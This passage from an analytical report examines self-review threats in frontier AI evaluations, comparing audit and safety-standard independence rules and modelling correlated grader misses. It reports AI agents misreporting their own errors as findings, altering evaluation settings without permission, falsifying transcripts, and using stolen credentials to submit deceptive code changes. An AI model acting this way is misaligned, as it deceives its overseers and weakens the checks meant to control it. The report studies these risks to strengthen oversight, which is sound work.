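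Hiding the author's name is a weak protection, because a model can show this bias without seeing its name, and the evidence on the effect of names is mixed. Swapping the labels on two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference on one set of articles but made no clear difference on another. In the medical experiment, telling graders which answer was theirs reduced their bias by about 8%.

Shared taste resembles self-review much less. Khullar and colleagues summarise work by Wataoka and others, who traced self-preference to familiarity, because models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, as their own text is. Such a grader would score another writer's work just as highly if it were in the same style. The nearest human equivalent is an examiner who gives high marks to essays that sound like the examiner's own. This bias does the most damage when a grader compares people's work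 with a model's, or when a wrong answer is fluently written.

Shared blind spots are probably the most serious of the three for safety evaluations. In the experiments by Roytburg and colleagues, graders often chose wrong answers to questions they had got wrong, whichever model had written them. The researchers repeated their analysis using only cases where another model had given the same wrong answer as the grader, and reached similar conclusions. The repeat analysis is indirect evidence about how often models make the same mistakes, because the researchers selected questions that both models had failed. It does show that a grader can approve a mistake it shares without favouring the model that made it, so a second grader may add less protection than a developer expects.

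Roytburg and colleagues get a better measure of favouritism by subtracting these mistakes, but a regulator who relies on the grades needs to know about all the mistakes, because a missed danger is just as dangerous when the grader would also have missed it in a rival's model. According to Khullar and colleagues, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that self-preference causes the most trouble when the model's own answer is wrong. Strong models may therefore grade well on average and still fail on the hardest questions, which often decide whether a model is over a threshold.

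When the grader and the author of a mistake come from the same developer, they can share a blind spot, much as the evaluation team at Tarn didn't suspect its own exercises. Epoch found a case of this when an AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The agent set the limit on their response length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, when the fault was in its own set-up. A different model reviewing the results might also have missed the error, but it would not have been overlooking its own earlier decision.

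## Safeguards when the developer's models take part in the evaluation

A developer's model can distort an evaluation without grading anything. Suppose some of Tarn's 40 hacking exercises keep crashing, and the engineers ask the new model to repair the program that runs them. The model shortens a time limit, the crashes stop, and nobody looks closely at the change. If the new limit stopped the six near misses just before they would have succeeded, the university laboratory would correctly mark all six as failures, and Tarn would wrongly conclude that its model was below the threshold.

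A better grader wouldn't help, because the mistake is already in the transcripts. Tarn might also have the model sort the logs, explain the near misses and draft the four-page summary for the safety committee. Each job would be another point where the company relies on its own product to judge that product.

### Test code, analysis and drafts

Anthropic already uses its models this way. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it wrote that it had used the model extensively to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". It acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the software meant to measure it, and that teams in a hurry might accept code changes they don't fully understand. Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent goals of its own,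 and it thinks its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with such goals.

Citing the lack of evidence as a defence is partly circular, because tests that Opus 4.6 helped to repair are weaker evidence about Opus 4.6 than tests it did not work on. The argument from training methods avoids this circularity but addresses only deliberate interference. A model without hidden goals can still fix a crash in a way that also lowers a score, and ordinary bugs are probably the more common danger at present.

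The models' share of the work has grown since then. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By September the figure was over 90%, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's stock market filing. According to the filing, the code contributed per engineer per day was also more than 45 times the 2024 level. These figures cover the whole company, and the amount of code is a poor measure of its importance. But the trend probably extends to evaluation software, and nobody can read 45 times as much code as carefully as before.

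Claude's part in research is harder to measure. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide their computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese summary, reports that Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised.

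To calculate this figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how the work was done, and a separate Claude grader rated how automated it was. Claude therefore helped produce the estimate of how much Anthropic relies on it. The figure would be too high if the grader gave Claude too much credit or if the records left out work people did in conversation. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements.

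Models can also interfere with an evaluation on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI agents altered settings in some of the company's own evaluations without permission.

### When the investigators' assistant is also a suspect

Outside evaluators can have the same problem if they use the developer's models. The clearest example is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It examined how OpenAI agents came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

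Three people could not read all that material in six days, so METR "heavily delegated" the analysis to AI agents it described as "often-unreliable". These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. About 5% of the attacking agents were instances of Sol, and nearly all the others ran on an unreleased OpenAI model.

The analysts made some ordinary mistakes that METR didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR was also concerned that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analyst to check, and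 it said the first might have overstated the problem. Part of its reasoning was that other agents had approved the plan, which *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers agreed.

This leniency may not be self-review, although it looks like it. Most of the transcripts came from the unreleased model rather than from Sol, and an analyst that adopts the point of view of whatever it reads would be just as lenient towards a rival's agents. Finding out would require having another developer's model read the same transcripts. METR didn't catch Sol lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied.

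METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation (though it accepted about $400,000 of free use of the model), and the investigators reached their own conclusions. But they learned much of what they knew about the transcripts through an OpenAI model. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, count this among the limits of an otherwise valuable visit. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but it also says that the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time it had. Time also limits the safeguards below, since most of them use some of the human time that the models were supposed to save.

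### Recording the model's part

A developer can start by recording which model wrote or changed each part of the test software, ran the tests, analysed the results and drafted the conclusions. The record doesn't remove any threat, but readers need it to see where the threats are. For example, they can't tell whether Tarn relied on its own earlier work unless they know that the new model changed the time limit.

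Software teams already keep a history of changes, so recording the models' involvement takes little extra work, but making the record useful is harder. If models write over 90% of the code, a label such as "AI-assisted" would apply to almost everything. It would be more helpful to mark the changes that could affect a score and name the person who understood and approved each one.

The record must also be kept where the models can't alter it. METR estimated that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but more successful falsifications would be harder to find.

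Once the developer has such a record, it can eliminate one threat by barring the model under test from working on its own evaluation. An older model could repair Tarn's test program instead. That would probably take longer, and the older model might share some of the new one's blind spots, but it would prevent the new model from influencing its own score through the software.

### Hiding the author from the grader

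Removing names and putting the work into a new conversation takes almost no effort and prevents most self-attribution. It is less effective at stopping a grader from recognizing its own style, and it does not help catch errors that both the grader and the author tend to miss.

A developer could also have another model rewrite the text to disguise its style. That is reasonable for an essay or a summary, but risky in a safety evaluation, where the exact wording may be the evidence. A paraphrase might remove the one hesitant phrase that suggested the model knew it was doing something wrong, and rewriting code might change whether it works.

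### Using another developer's grader

A grader model from another company is less likely to recognise the work as its own or to share all the blind spots of the model that produced it. The main drawback is that Tarn would have to send a competitor confidential transcripts from an unreleased model, and for a biological weapons test those transcripts might contain dangerous information. Tarn could avoid this by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers, though such a model might be a weaker grader.

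Another company's model may also refuse to do the grading. METR's analysts at first had trouble with OpenAI's filters against hacking, and METR called it crucial that OpenAI let it use the model without those filters. A developer that uses a rival's model to grade hacking exercises would need a similar exception from the rival.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. Both relaxed some of the filters around their models so that the tests could run. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most of its tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Its own models answered more questions but made more mistakes.

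In the exchange, each company evaluated models it hadn't built. But each used tests it had designed while working on its own models, and then judged whether those tests had worked. Anthropic also relied heavily on an automated auditor built on Claude. Competitors have a reason to find fault with each other, but a mutual exchange also gives them a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's favourable result for o3 is some evidence that rivalry didn't decide the outcome. All the models were already public, so the exercise didn't test whether rivals would cooperate when a bad result could delay a launch.

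### How much a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss 20% of the faults in a set of transcripts and their misses are independent, 4% of the faults (20% of 20%) will get past both. Two models that learned from similar data will probably miss many of the same faults, so more than 4% will get past both.

Let p be the share of faults that each reviewer misses, and r the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if knowing that one reviewer missed a fault tells us nothing about whether the other did, and 1 if they miss exactly the same faults. The share that both miss is:

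p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the share that independent reviewers would both miss, and the second is the extra overlap. If p is 0.2 and r is 0.5, the total is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. So 12% of the faults get past both reviewers, three times as many as if the reviewers were independent.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
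|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

This affects which second grader a developer should choose. Suppose Tarn can add either a sibling model that misses 20% of faults, with a correlation of 0.5, or a weaker model from elsewhere that misses 40% but is independent of the first grader. Both graders would miss 12% of faults with the sibling and 8% with the weaker model (0.2 × 0.4). When the two graders miss different shares, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). The weaker model is the better choice if its correlation with the first grader is below about 0.2.

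Using another company's model as the second reviewer doesn't guarantee that the two models' misses will have a low correlation. If some faults are so subtle that every current model misses them, any two models will have correlated misses, whoever built them. A person might then be a better second reviewer than any model, even if the person makes more mistakes overall.

Adding a second reviewer also increases the number of false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of the sound transcripts and their errors are independent, about 10% of the sound transcripts will have at least one flag, and somebody has to check them. Tarn could reduce that work by acting only when both reviewers object, but then it would miss any fault that either of them missed.

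### Checking against human labels

A developer can have people mark a set of outputs and compare their marks with the grader's. The comparison shows how many faults the grader misses and whether it is too lenient or too strict.

Overall agreement between a model grader and human reviewers can be misleading when faults are rare. If the reviewers find dangerous behaviour in 20 of 1,000 transcripts, a grader that passes every transcript will still agree with them 98% of the time. The developer should therefore report separately how many of the dangerous transcripts the grader caught and how many of the harmless ones it flagged.

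Human reviewers should also mark the transcripts before they see the grader's scores. ACCA's edition of the accountants' Code warns of anchoring bias, in which people judge later information inadequately because they measure it against what they learned first. A reviewer who knows the grader gave a transcript 9 out of 10 is likely to look less hard for faults.

Labels are expensive, especially when only a few specialists can recognise a dangerous answer, and specialists disagree. Labels also go out of date, since those on an older model's output may be a poor guide to how the grader treats a new model, particularly if the new model makes subtler mistakes. If the team that designed the test also writes the labels, the grader will learn the team's assumptions, or at least be tested against them.

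### Planting known faults

A developer can also insert faults deliberately and count how many the reviewers find. This suits the problem with Tarn's time limit better than human marking, because someone could put a similar bug into a copy of the test program and see whether anyone notices.

Planted faults can also be used to estimate r. Suppose Tarn plants 200 faults and has two graders look for them separately:

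| | Second grader finds it | Second grader misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader finds it** | 144 | 16 |
| **First grader misses it** | 16 | 24 |

Each grader misses 40 of the 200 faults, so the miss rate p is 0.2. Both graders miss the same 24 faults, or 12%. Independent graders would both miss 4%, so the excess is 8 percentage points. Dividing 0.08 by p(1 − p), which is 0.16, gives a correlation r of 0.5 between the graders' misses.

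With 200 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for r is about 0.35 to 0.65. With only 50, it would be about 0.2 to 0.8, which is too wide to distinguish a fairly independent second grader from a nearly useless one.

The estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones, which won't include any that nobody at the company has imagined. Real faults are probably harder to find, and the graders may be more likely to miss the same ones. Having someone outside the evaluation team choose the faults to plant would help.

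Tarn should also include faults in text or code that the model under test wrote, because Khullar and colleagues found that a monitor can look almost perfect on other models' work and still be too lenient with its own. One way is to collect the model's failed attempts and run them to confirm that they fail.

Planting bugs has some risks. A developer that forgets to remove one damages its real evaluation. A model may also detect that a fault is artificial and behave more carefully than usual. METR had a similar worry that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's tests.

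### Having people redo a sample

People can check a model's analysis by reading it or by redoing some of the work from the original data. Reading is quicker, but it leaves them open to automation bias, which the accountants' Code warns against. When the system comes from their own company, automation bias adds to the self-review threat, since they may trust the result because a machine produced it and also because their company built it.

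The Code suggests using technology to analyse data in complicated cases, but it treats undue reliance on technology as a threat to objectivity, alongside undue reliance on people and organisations. To reduce bias, it suggests seeking expert advice, consulting others and training staff to recognise bias. These measures may help, but awareness of automation bias is little use to reviewers who have no time to act on it. METR's investigators knew that their AI analysts were unreliable and still had to defer to them to a substantial extent, because the analysts had produced well over a thousand pages and the passages they picked out were hard to interpret without reading a lot of the surrounding text.

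When people redo the work themselves, they avoid some of these problems, at least for the part they redo. METR managed this for a few narrow questions. For example, it tested its method of reconstructing when the agents had acted by comparing it with exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. The sample was small, but METR's analysts hadn't produced those times themselves.

The sample needs to be random to show how often the model is wrong. If people redo 100 randomly chosen items and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%. That may be good enough for something as common as a grading error, but it is very little evidence about a rare but serious failure.

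IT之家 reports that one of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, and that people review roughly the 50 with the highest priority. This is a sensible way to look for the worst cases. If 100 of the 100,000 contained something serious, a random sample of 50 would have only about a 5% chance of including even one. But reviewing the top 50 can't show how many serious cases the system missed or gave a low priority. To estimate that, people would also have to review some lower-priority conversations and some that the system never flagged.

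A developer can similarly divide its sample between random items and those on which the decision depends. At Tarn, the six near misses matter most, because three more successes would have put the model over the threshold. An engineer who reads the model's explanation may be convinced that poor planning caused these failures. Rerunning the six exercises with the original test program would instead show that they finish under the old time limit.

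## Separating roles inside the developer

Rerunning six exercises takes little time, but someone at Tarn has to think of doing it, and the engineers who accepted the model's repair are the least likely to. The obvious remedy is to ask a colleague who took no part in the work. Accountants, software engineers, inspectors and internal auditors all have rules on how separate that colleague must be, but they disagree about whether one organisation can provide enough separation.

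### When a colleague's review is enough

The accountants' Code allows an audit firm to sell most audit clients another service, such as advice on raising finance, even if doing so would create a self-review threat, as long as the firm applies a safeguard. ACCA's edition gives three examples of safeguards. The firm can use staff outside the audit team to provide the service, have a suitable reviewer who did not help provide the service check it or the audit work, or ask an authority, such as the tax office, to approve the outcome in advance.

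Tarn could copy the first two fairly easily. One group could write the hacking exercises and another could interpret the scores, or someone from a different team could check the interpretation. The third would need a regulator willing to approve Tarn's test before the company used it.

The Code is much stricter when the client is a public interest entity, such as a listed company. The firm must then refuse any service that might create a self-review threat to its audit of the accounts, however small the sums. The main exception is advice on matters that come up during the audit, such as a proposed correction to the books, provided the firm leaves the decisions to management.

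The Code treats advocacy threats more leniently than self-review threats. An audit firm that gives a listed client corporate finance advice may look like the client's promoter, and the Code accepts separate staff as a possible safeguard against that. If the same advice might create a self-review threat, the firm must decline to give it, even if it could use separate staff. The Code also bars audit firms from promoting or underwriting a client's shares, and from arguing a public interest entity's case in court.

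### Why self-review gets the stricter rule

The Code justifies the ban by saying that the public expects more independence from the auditor of a public interest entity, which makes the reasonable and informed third party test stricter. It then asserts that a self-review threat at such a client "cannot be eliminated" and that no safeguard can reduce it enough. This doesn't explain why using separate staff can contain an advocacy threat but not a self-review threat.

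The definitions suggest that a firm can address an advocacy threat by keeping the people who did the advocacy off the audit. Reassigning people doesn't remove a self-review threat, which comes from relying on work done anywhere in the firm, because any colleague the firm chooses as a reviewer will still be relying on that work.

Cost probably matters as well. A listed company can buy its advice from another firm, so the ban costs little. Banning clients from paying for their own audits, which creates a self-interest threat, would mean finding another way to fund auditing. The ban's low cost may also help explain why the Code is so strict about self-review, even though studies of restatements found little sign that other services harmed audits. The rule doesn't depend on a large measured effect if it is meant to protect independence in appearance.

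Neither regime applies to a developer's internal reviewers, and the ban covers only audits of financial statements. But a frontier developer is much closer to a public interest entity than to an ordinary client, because its mistakes could hurt people who have never dealt with it and can't inspect its evidence, and because its conclusions involve a lot of judgement.

The strongest argument against applying the ban is that few organisations can write a good test of a model's hacking ability, whereas auditors can refuse work because other firms can do it. A developer also has to test its own model, just as a company has to keep its own books. The ban would therefore make most sense if it applied only to the final judgement. Tarn's staff could write the exercises and report a score of 17, but someone outside Tarn would decide whether that score supported the safety claim.

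A developer could use the ordinary rules for a model that is clearly far below every threshold and the stricter ones as its models approach a threshold. Under the Code, when a client becomes a public interest entity, its auditor must end any service that the stricter rules forbid and agree with the client's board on how to deal with the remaining threats. The Code suggests, for example, having another firm review or redo the affected audit work. Similarly, a developer whose models have become dangerous could have someone else redo the older evaluations it still relies on.

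### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Software engineers have a practice called independent verification and validation. Verification checks that a product meets its requirements, and validation checks that it does what its users need. The main standard is IEEE 1012, from the engineers' association IEEE. In the current edition, IEEE (2024) sets requirements that vary with a system's integrity level, which broadly reflects how serious a failure would be. Engineers usually divide independence into three parts:

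- **Technical:** the reviewers didn't build the system, and they form their own view of the problem instead of adopting the builders'.
- **Managerial:** the reviewers decide what to examine and when, and can report their findings without the builders' approval.
- **Financial:** the builders don't control the reviewers' budget.

JDN's *Section 2.2 Definition of V&V and IV&V*, a Malaysian government guide, requires these kinds of independence at every stage from requirements to maintenance. For an AI evaluation, financial independence should cover computing power and access to the model. If Tarn's reviewers had to ask the head of research for both, they might not be able to continue elicitation for a second week, even if they thought the engineers had stopped too early.

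NASA defends the practice by citing its experience. Even on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, which had the agency's best engineers, problems were discovered well after operations had begun. NASA found that new methods, tools and perspectives uncovered problems that others had missed. This is partly the verification programme's endorsement of its own work, but it is consistent with what Singer and Zhang found when Andersen's clients changed auditors.

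An annex to the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 also covers reviews by the developer's own staff, preferably people who weren't directly involved in building the system. It treats all three kinds of independence as compromised in these reviews, but still allows them where the staff's knowledge of the system is worth more than an outsider's objectivity.

### More independence for greater hazards

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that protect people from machinery and industrial processes. It ties the assessor's independence to a safety integrity level (SIL), which is higher where a failure would be worse. Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, adapted the scale for US mines from the 1998 edition:

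| Who assesses the system | SIL 1: minor injury | SIL 2: serious injury | SIL 3: life-threatening injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Not recommended |
| Independent department | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Third party | No recommendation | No recommendation | Highly recommended |

An independent person is someone who had no direct responsibility for the phase of work being assessed, and an independent department is one separate from the departments that did that work. Sammarco and Fries also list reasons to choose a higher degree of independence, including a complex or novel design, unfamiliar technology and a lack of service history. Almost all of these reasons apply to a new frontier model.

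"Third party" here has an unusual meaning that includes another division or a subsidiary of the same company, if its management and other resources are separate from those of the people who did the work. Omron, a maker of industrial controls, reproduces IEC guidance with the same interpretation. A company with a skilled and properly separate internal unit may be able to use it even where the standard calls for an independent organisation, while a company without one may have to hire outsiders even where the standard requires only an independent person. By contrast, GAO would treat a subsidiary under common control as part of the same organisation. The IEC approach lets large companies benefit from real internal separation, but even separately managed units ultimately report to the same chief executive.

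Assessors are also supposed to start early. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) describes a common misconception that the assessment is a final audit, when the standard expects several assessments over the life of a project. Intertek sells these assessments, but the advice is sensible. An assessor who arrived at Tarn after the model had scored 17 would find it hard to question the threat scenario, because all the exercises were based on it.

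The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. A third edition is in development, with voting closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds separate minimum levels of independence for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. It also sorts AI software into three classes. It covers the first class, and the second if extra requirements are met. For the third, it offers safety integrity levels only for the hardware that runs the software. A large language model would probably fall into the third class, because there is no accepted method yet for showing that it meets a safety integrity level. Tarn could therefore adopt the scale of independence, but it couldn't use the standard to show that its model was safe.

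### Inspectors and internal auditors

ISO/IEC 17020 is the standard for inspection bodies, which check items such as lifts and pressure vessels against requirements. Its third edition replaced the 2012 version in March 2026, and inspection bodies have three years to switch, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. The standard now has two categories of inspection body, type A and type non-A.

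A type A inspection body can't belong to a legal entity that designs, makes, supplies or uses the items it inspects, or similar competing items. According to *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from Australia's accreditation authority, NATA, the body also can't be linked to a separate company that does any of these things through common owners, shared board appointees or the same senior management, unless the link can't influence the outcome. An evaluation team inside a developer therefore can't be type A. Neither can a rival developer, because it makes competing items, so the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models wouldn't have qualified.

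An internal team could qualify as a type non-A inspection body. The organisation must keep responsibility for inspection adequately separate from its other activities, and the same person can't both design an item and inspect it. An inspection scheme can waive the second rule if this doesn't compromise the results. According to NATA's comparison, the new non-A requirements come from the loosest of the three types in the 2012 edition. A company can therefore call its team a non-A inspection body with little separation between inspection and its other work.

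Both types must meet the same impartiality rules, one of which bars employers from paying people involved in inspections in a way that influences the results. Paying them in Tarn shares would be hard to reconcile with that rule if the shares' value depended on the launch.

Internal auditors use a waiting period. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), auditors must not assess specific activities for which they were previously responsible, and their objectivity is presumed to be impaired if they had that responsibility within the past 12 months. The waiting period suits a company where people move between teams. An engineer who helped train Tarn's model and then joined the evaluation team would have to leave evaluating that model to others for a year.

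A twelve-month wait before people can evaluate their own earlier work is awkward for AI. Skilled evaluators are scarce, so barring one for a year may leave nobody competent to do the work. The wait may also achieve little, because test exercises can stay in use long after their author has changed jobs. If nobody has re-examined them, the company is still relying on its own untested judgement when the year ends.

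Under the IIA standards, if the head of internal audit also runs another part of the business, someone outside the audit function must oversee any audit of that part. At a developer, this would apply to a head of evaluations who also ran the safeguards team. If an impairment is unavoidable, the auditors must disclose it, and they can postpone the work, narrow it, or hire outsiders to do or supervise it.

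### What each separation would change at Tarn

Tarn already looks well organised, because most of the self-review links in its eight steps connect colleagues in different teams. Only three connect people to their own work. The evaluation team interprets the results of its own exercises, the safeguards team tests the protections it built, and the chief executive and safety committee will rely on this release decision when they consider the next model.

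| Separation | What it would change | What Tarn would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A different person reviews each step | Someone new explains the near misses, and someone new attacks the protections | The scenario, the threshold and the elicitation |
| Twelve-month wait | People who change teams don't review their own recent work | Everything another team did, and old exercises nobody has re-examined |
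| Separate department | Evaluators no longer share a manager with the people whose work they check | Any earlier step the department isn't asked to reopen |
| Technical independence | Reviewers question the scenario and write some exercises themselves | The company's data, and any step they decide not to re-examine |
| Managerial and financial independence | Reviewers can insist on rerunning the near misses and have the computing power to do it | The same earlier work, unless they use their freedom to reopen it |
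| Type A inspection | An outside body reaches its own conclusion | Whatever that body accepts from Tarn |

Separating roles inside Tarn can substantially reduce a self-review threat but can't remove it. The size of the reduction depends on what the reviewer is free to question. If a manager from another department checks only whether 17 is less than 20, the check is independent but almost useless. A member of the evaluation team who is allowed to challenge the threat scenario might find more.

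Tarn should therefore start with the judgements that could change its decision. Its model fell three exercises short, so a second team could spend another week on elicitation, using its own tools, and examine the near misses before reading the evaluation team's explanation. If the second team also got 17, Tarn would have somewhat more reason to believe that the engineers hadn't stopped too soon. More runs can't test the threat scenario, but someone outside the threat team could, with little effort, write a short argument against it before anyone built the tests.

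The next evaluation could compare the new model with the last fully assessed one, even if that was several releases ago. The safety committee would still rely on the company's judgement, but it would see the whole change in capability since that assessment instead of only the change since the previous release.

### Internal critics, complaints and boards

Developers already have several kinds of internal check. Anthropic, for example, has an Alignment Stress-Testing team to look for weaknesses in the company's alignment work and evaluations. In October 2025, Anthropic published the team's review of the company's pilot sabotage report alongside METR's review. Readers can therefore compare an internal critic with an external one, although publication doesn't make the team independent.

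At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and protections. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, the group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or their delegate decides. The group can be technically independent of the people who ran the tests, but it cannot stop a launch.

Employees who disagree need a way around their managers. In IFAC's example, a chief executive pressures the accounting director to approve an expansion "whatever it takes". Resigning would remove the threat but is probably premature. IFAC suggests that the director propose involving the board or consult outside lawyers who aren't part of the chief executive's team.

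Anthropic's October 2024 policy let staff report possible breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer. That officer also approved releases together with the chief executive, so some complaints would have concerned the officer's own decisions. The policy sent complaints about the officer to members of the board. But it covered only breaches of the policy, and an evaluator who thinks the test exercises were badly chosen may have no breach to report. It would be more useful to give that person the right to attach a dissent to the report that the decision-makers read.

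The board oversees the chief executive. OpenAI's directors created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. In September 2024 the company reconstituted it without Altman, under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and said it could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee would belong to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The committee has more managerial independence than any staff team, but company leaders brief it on the evaluations. If its members see only a four-page summary, as Tarn's committee did, they won't be able to tell whether they should stop a launch.

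Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from daily decisions. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors, eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Choosing directors gives the Trust influence over who supervises the chief executive, but doesn't involve re-examining any tests. The Trust's newer power to request external reviews is more directly relevant to self-review.

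Developers tend to split the kinds of independence between different bodies. Staff reviewers understand the tests but answer to management, while directors and trustees can challenge management but depend on it for information. A developer could reduce this split by having its internal critics report directly to the board committee, which would also set their budget and allocation of computing power. GAO accepts internal auditors as independent under similar conditions for reports inside an organisation.

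### Knowledge, access and one chief executive

Internal reviewers have advantages over external ones. They know which parts of the test software break, which results surprised people and which engineer to ask. They can read raw transcripts without negotiating for access, including those too dangerous to send outside the company. They can also object on the day a team chooses a threshold, whereas METR needed eleven weeks to estimate Anthropic's research speed. The credit rating agency's surveillance team is some evidence that a colleague in a different role can be a better judge.

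Those advantages are greatest for faults in the details, such as a shortened time limit or a broken exercise, and smaller for assumptions that the whole company shares. A separate department at Tarn might recruit from the same teams, read the same internal documents and also assume that the attacker is a lone amateur. Hiring some reviewers from outside AI, such as people who have investigated attacks on water companies, would probably help more than changing who reports to whom.

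Separation also does little to reduce pressure from senior leaders. The chief executive usually sets the launch date and controls the budgets and careers of both the people who run the tests and those who review them. Arthur Andersen's leaders overruled its internal standards group on Enron, and evaluators who know their own leaders can do the same may soften their findings before anyone asks them to.

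A board committee can protect internal evaluators only if it can prevail against the chief executive, and formal authority may not be enough. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors behind the dismissal lost their seats. The dispute wasn't about a particular safety evaluation, and the company has since changed its structure. But a committee that tried to halt a major launch could face similar opposition from employees and investors, many of whom would lose money if the launch were halted.

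## Bringing in outside evaluators without recreating the threat

An outside evaluator doesn't answer to Tarn's chief executive and took no part in building its model, so it avoids most of the problems that remain when a company separates roles internally. But over time, outsiders advise on thresholds, write tests and approve models, and they may later have to judge something that relies on that work. They also need money and access to the next model, and some would like a job at the company.

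### When an outsider has earlier work to defend

Suppose Tarn had asked a small nonprofit called Wick to help set the threshold for its hacking test, and Wick had recommended 20 exercises out of 40. A year later the model solves 17, and Tarn asks Wick to review its conclusion that light protections are enough. Wick owns no shares in Tarn and has never met the engineers. But to say that a model that solves 17 exercises is already dangerous, Wick would have to admit that its own advice was wrong.

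Wick has a self-review threat because the present judgement relies on one Wick made earlier. Hiring Wick still helps, because it did not work on the threat scenario, the exercises or the elicitation and can question all of them freely. However, readers may find Wick's self-review threat harder to see than Tarn's. They know that Tarn built the model, but "independently reviewed by Wick" on the cover doesn't show what Wick did the year before.

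Wick would have less to defend if it had only offered criticism. An evaluator that reports a flaw in a developer's protections and later checks whether it is still there is repeating a measurement, but one that designs the fix and then judges it is reviewing its own work. ICAEW draws the same distinction when it advises that assurers may criticise a client's draft but shouldn't write it, though a sufficiently detailed criticism amounts to a design.

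METR is a mild real-world example. It says on its website that it prototyped an approach in which developers plan their safeguards around measurements of what their models can do, and that many developers have since adopted policies based on it. When METR reviews a risk report under such a policy, it may be slow to question the approach itself. It is at least willing to criticise how a developer applies the approach. One of its objections to Anthropic's February 2026 report was that the company had asked the wrong question.

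Long assignments add to the problem. For embedded assessments, in which evaluators get access similar to an employee's, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous work with detailed public reports at least every quarter. This makes sense because models and internal systems change too fast for an annual visit. But by the fourth report, the evaluators would be relying on their own three earlier reports, and a mistake in the first could survive in all of them. Singer and Zhang found that errors in company accounts lasted longer when the auditor had served longer. A developer could limit the risk by having a second organisation redo the work behind one of the earlier conclusions each year.

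UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, has a much stricter rule: its programme evaluators must not have contributed to the programme at any time or in any way, and must have no prospect of future contracts in the area they are evaluating. The same rule in frontier AI would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. Tarn could adopt a narrower version that bars people from judging any threshold, test or protection they helped to design, and requires every outside report to list the evaluator's earlier work for the company.

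### Pay, future access and job offers

An evaluator that charges developers faces a self-interest threat, and the small number of developers makes it worse. Under the accountants' Code, if a listed client supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running, the firm must have an outside accountant review the audit. An evaluator whose only income was fees from frontier developers would need at least seven customers of equal size to stay below 15%.

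METR avoids financial dependence on AI developers by relying mainly on donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use significant free access to developers' models for evaluations and for its other research and engineering. If a developer withdrew that access, METR could still pay its staff, but they would have less to study.

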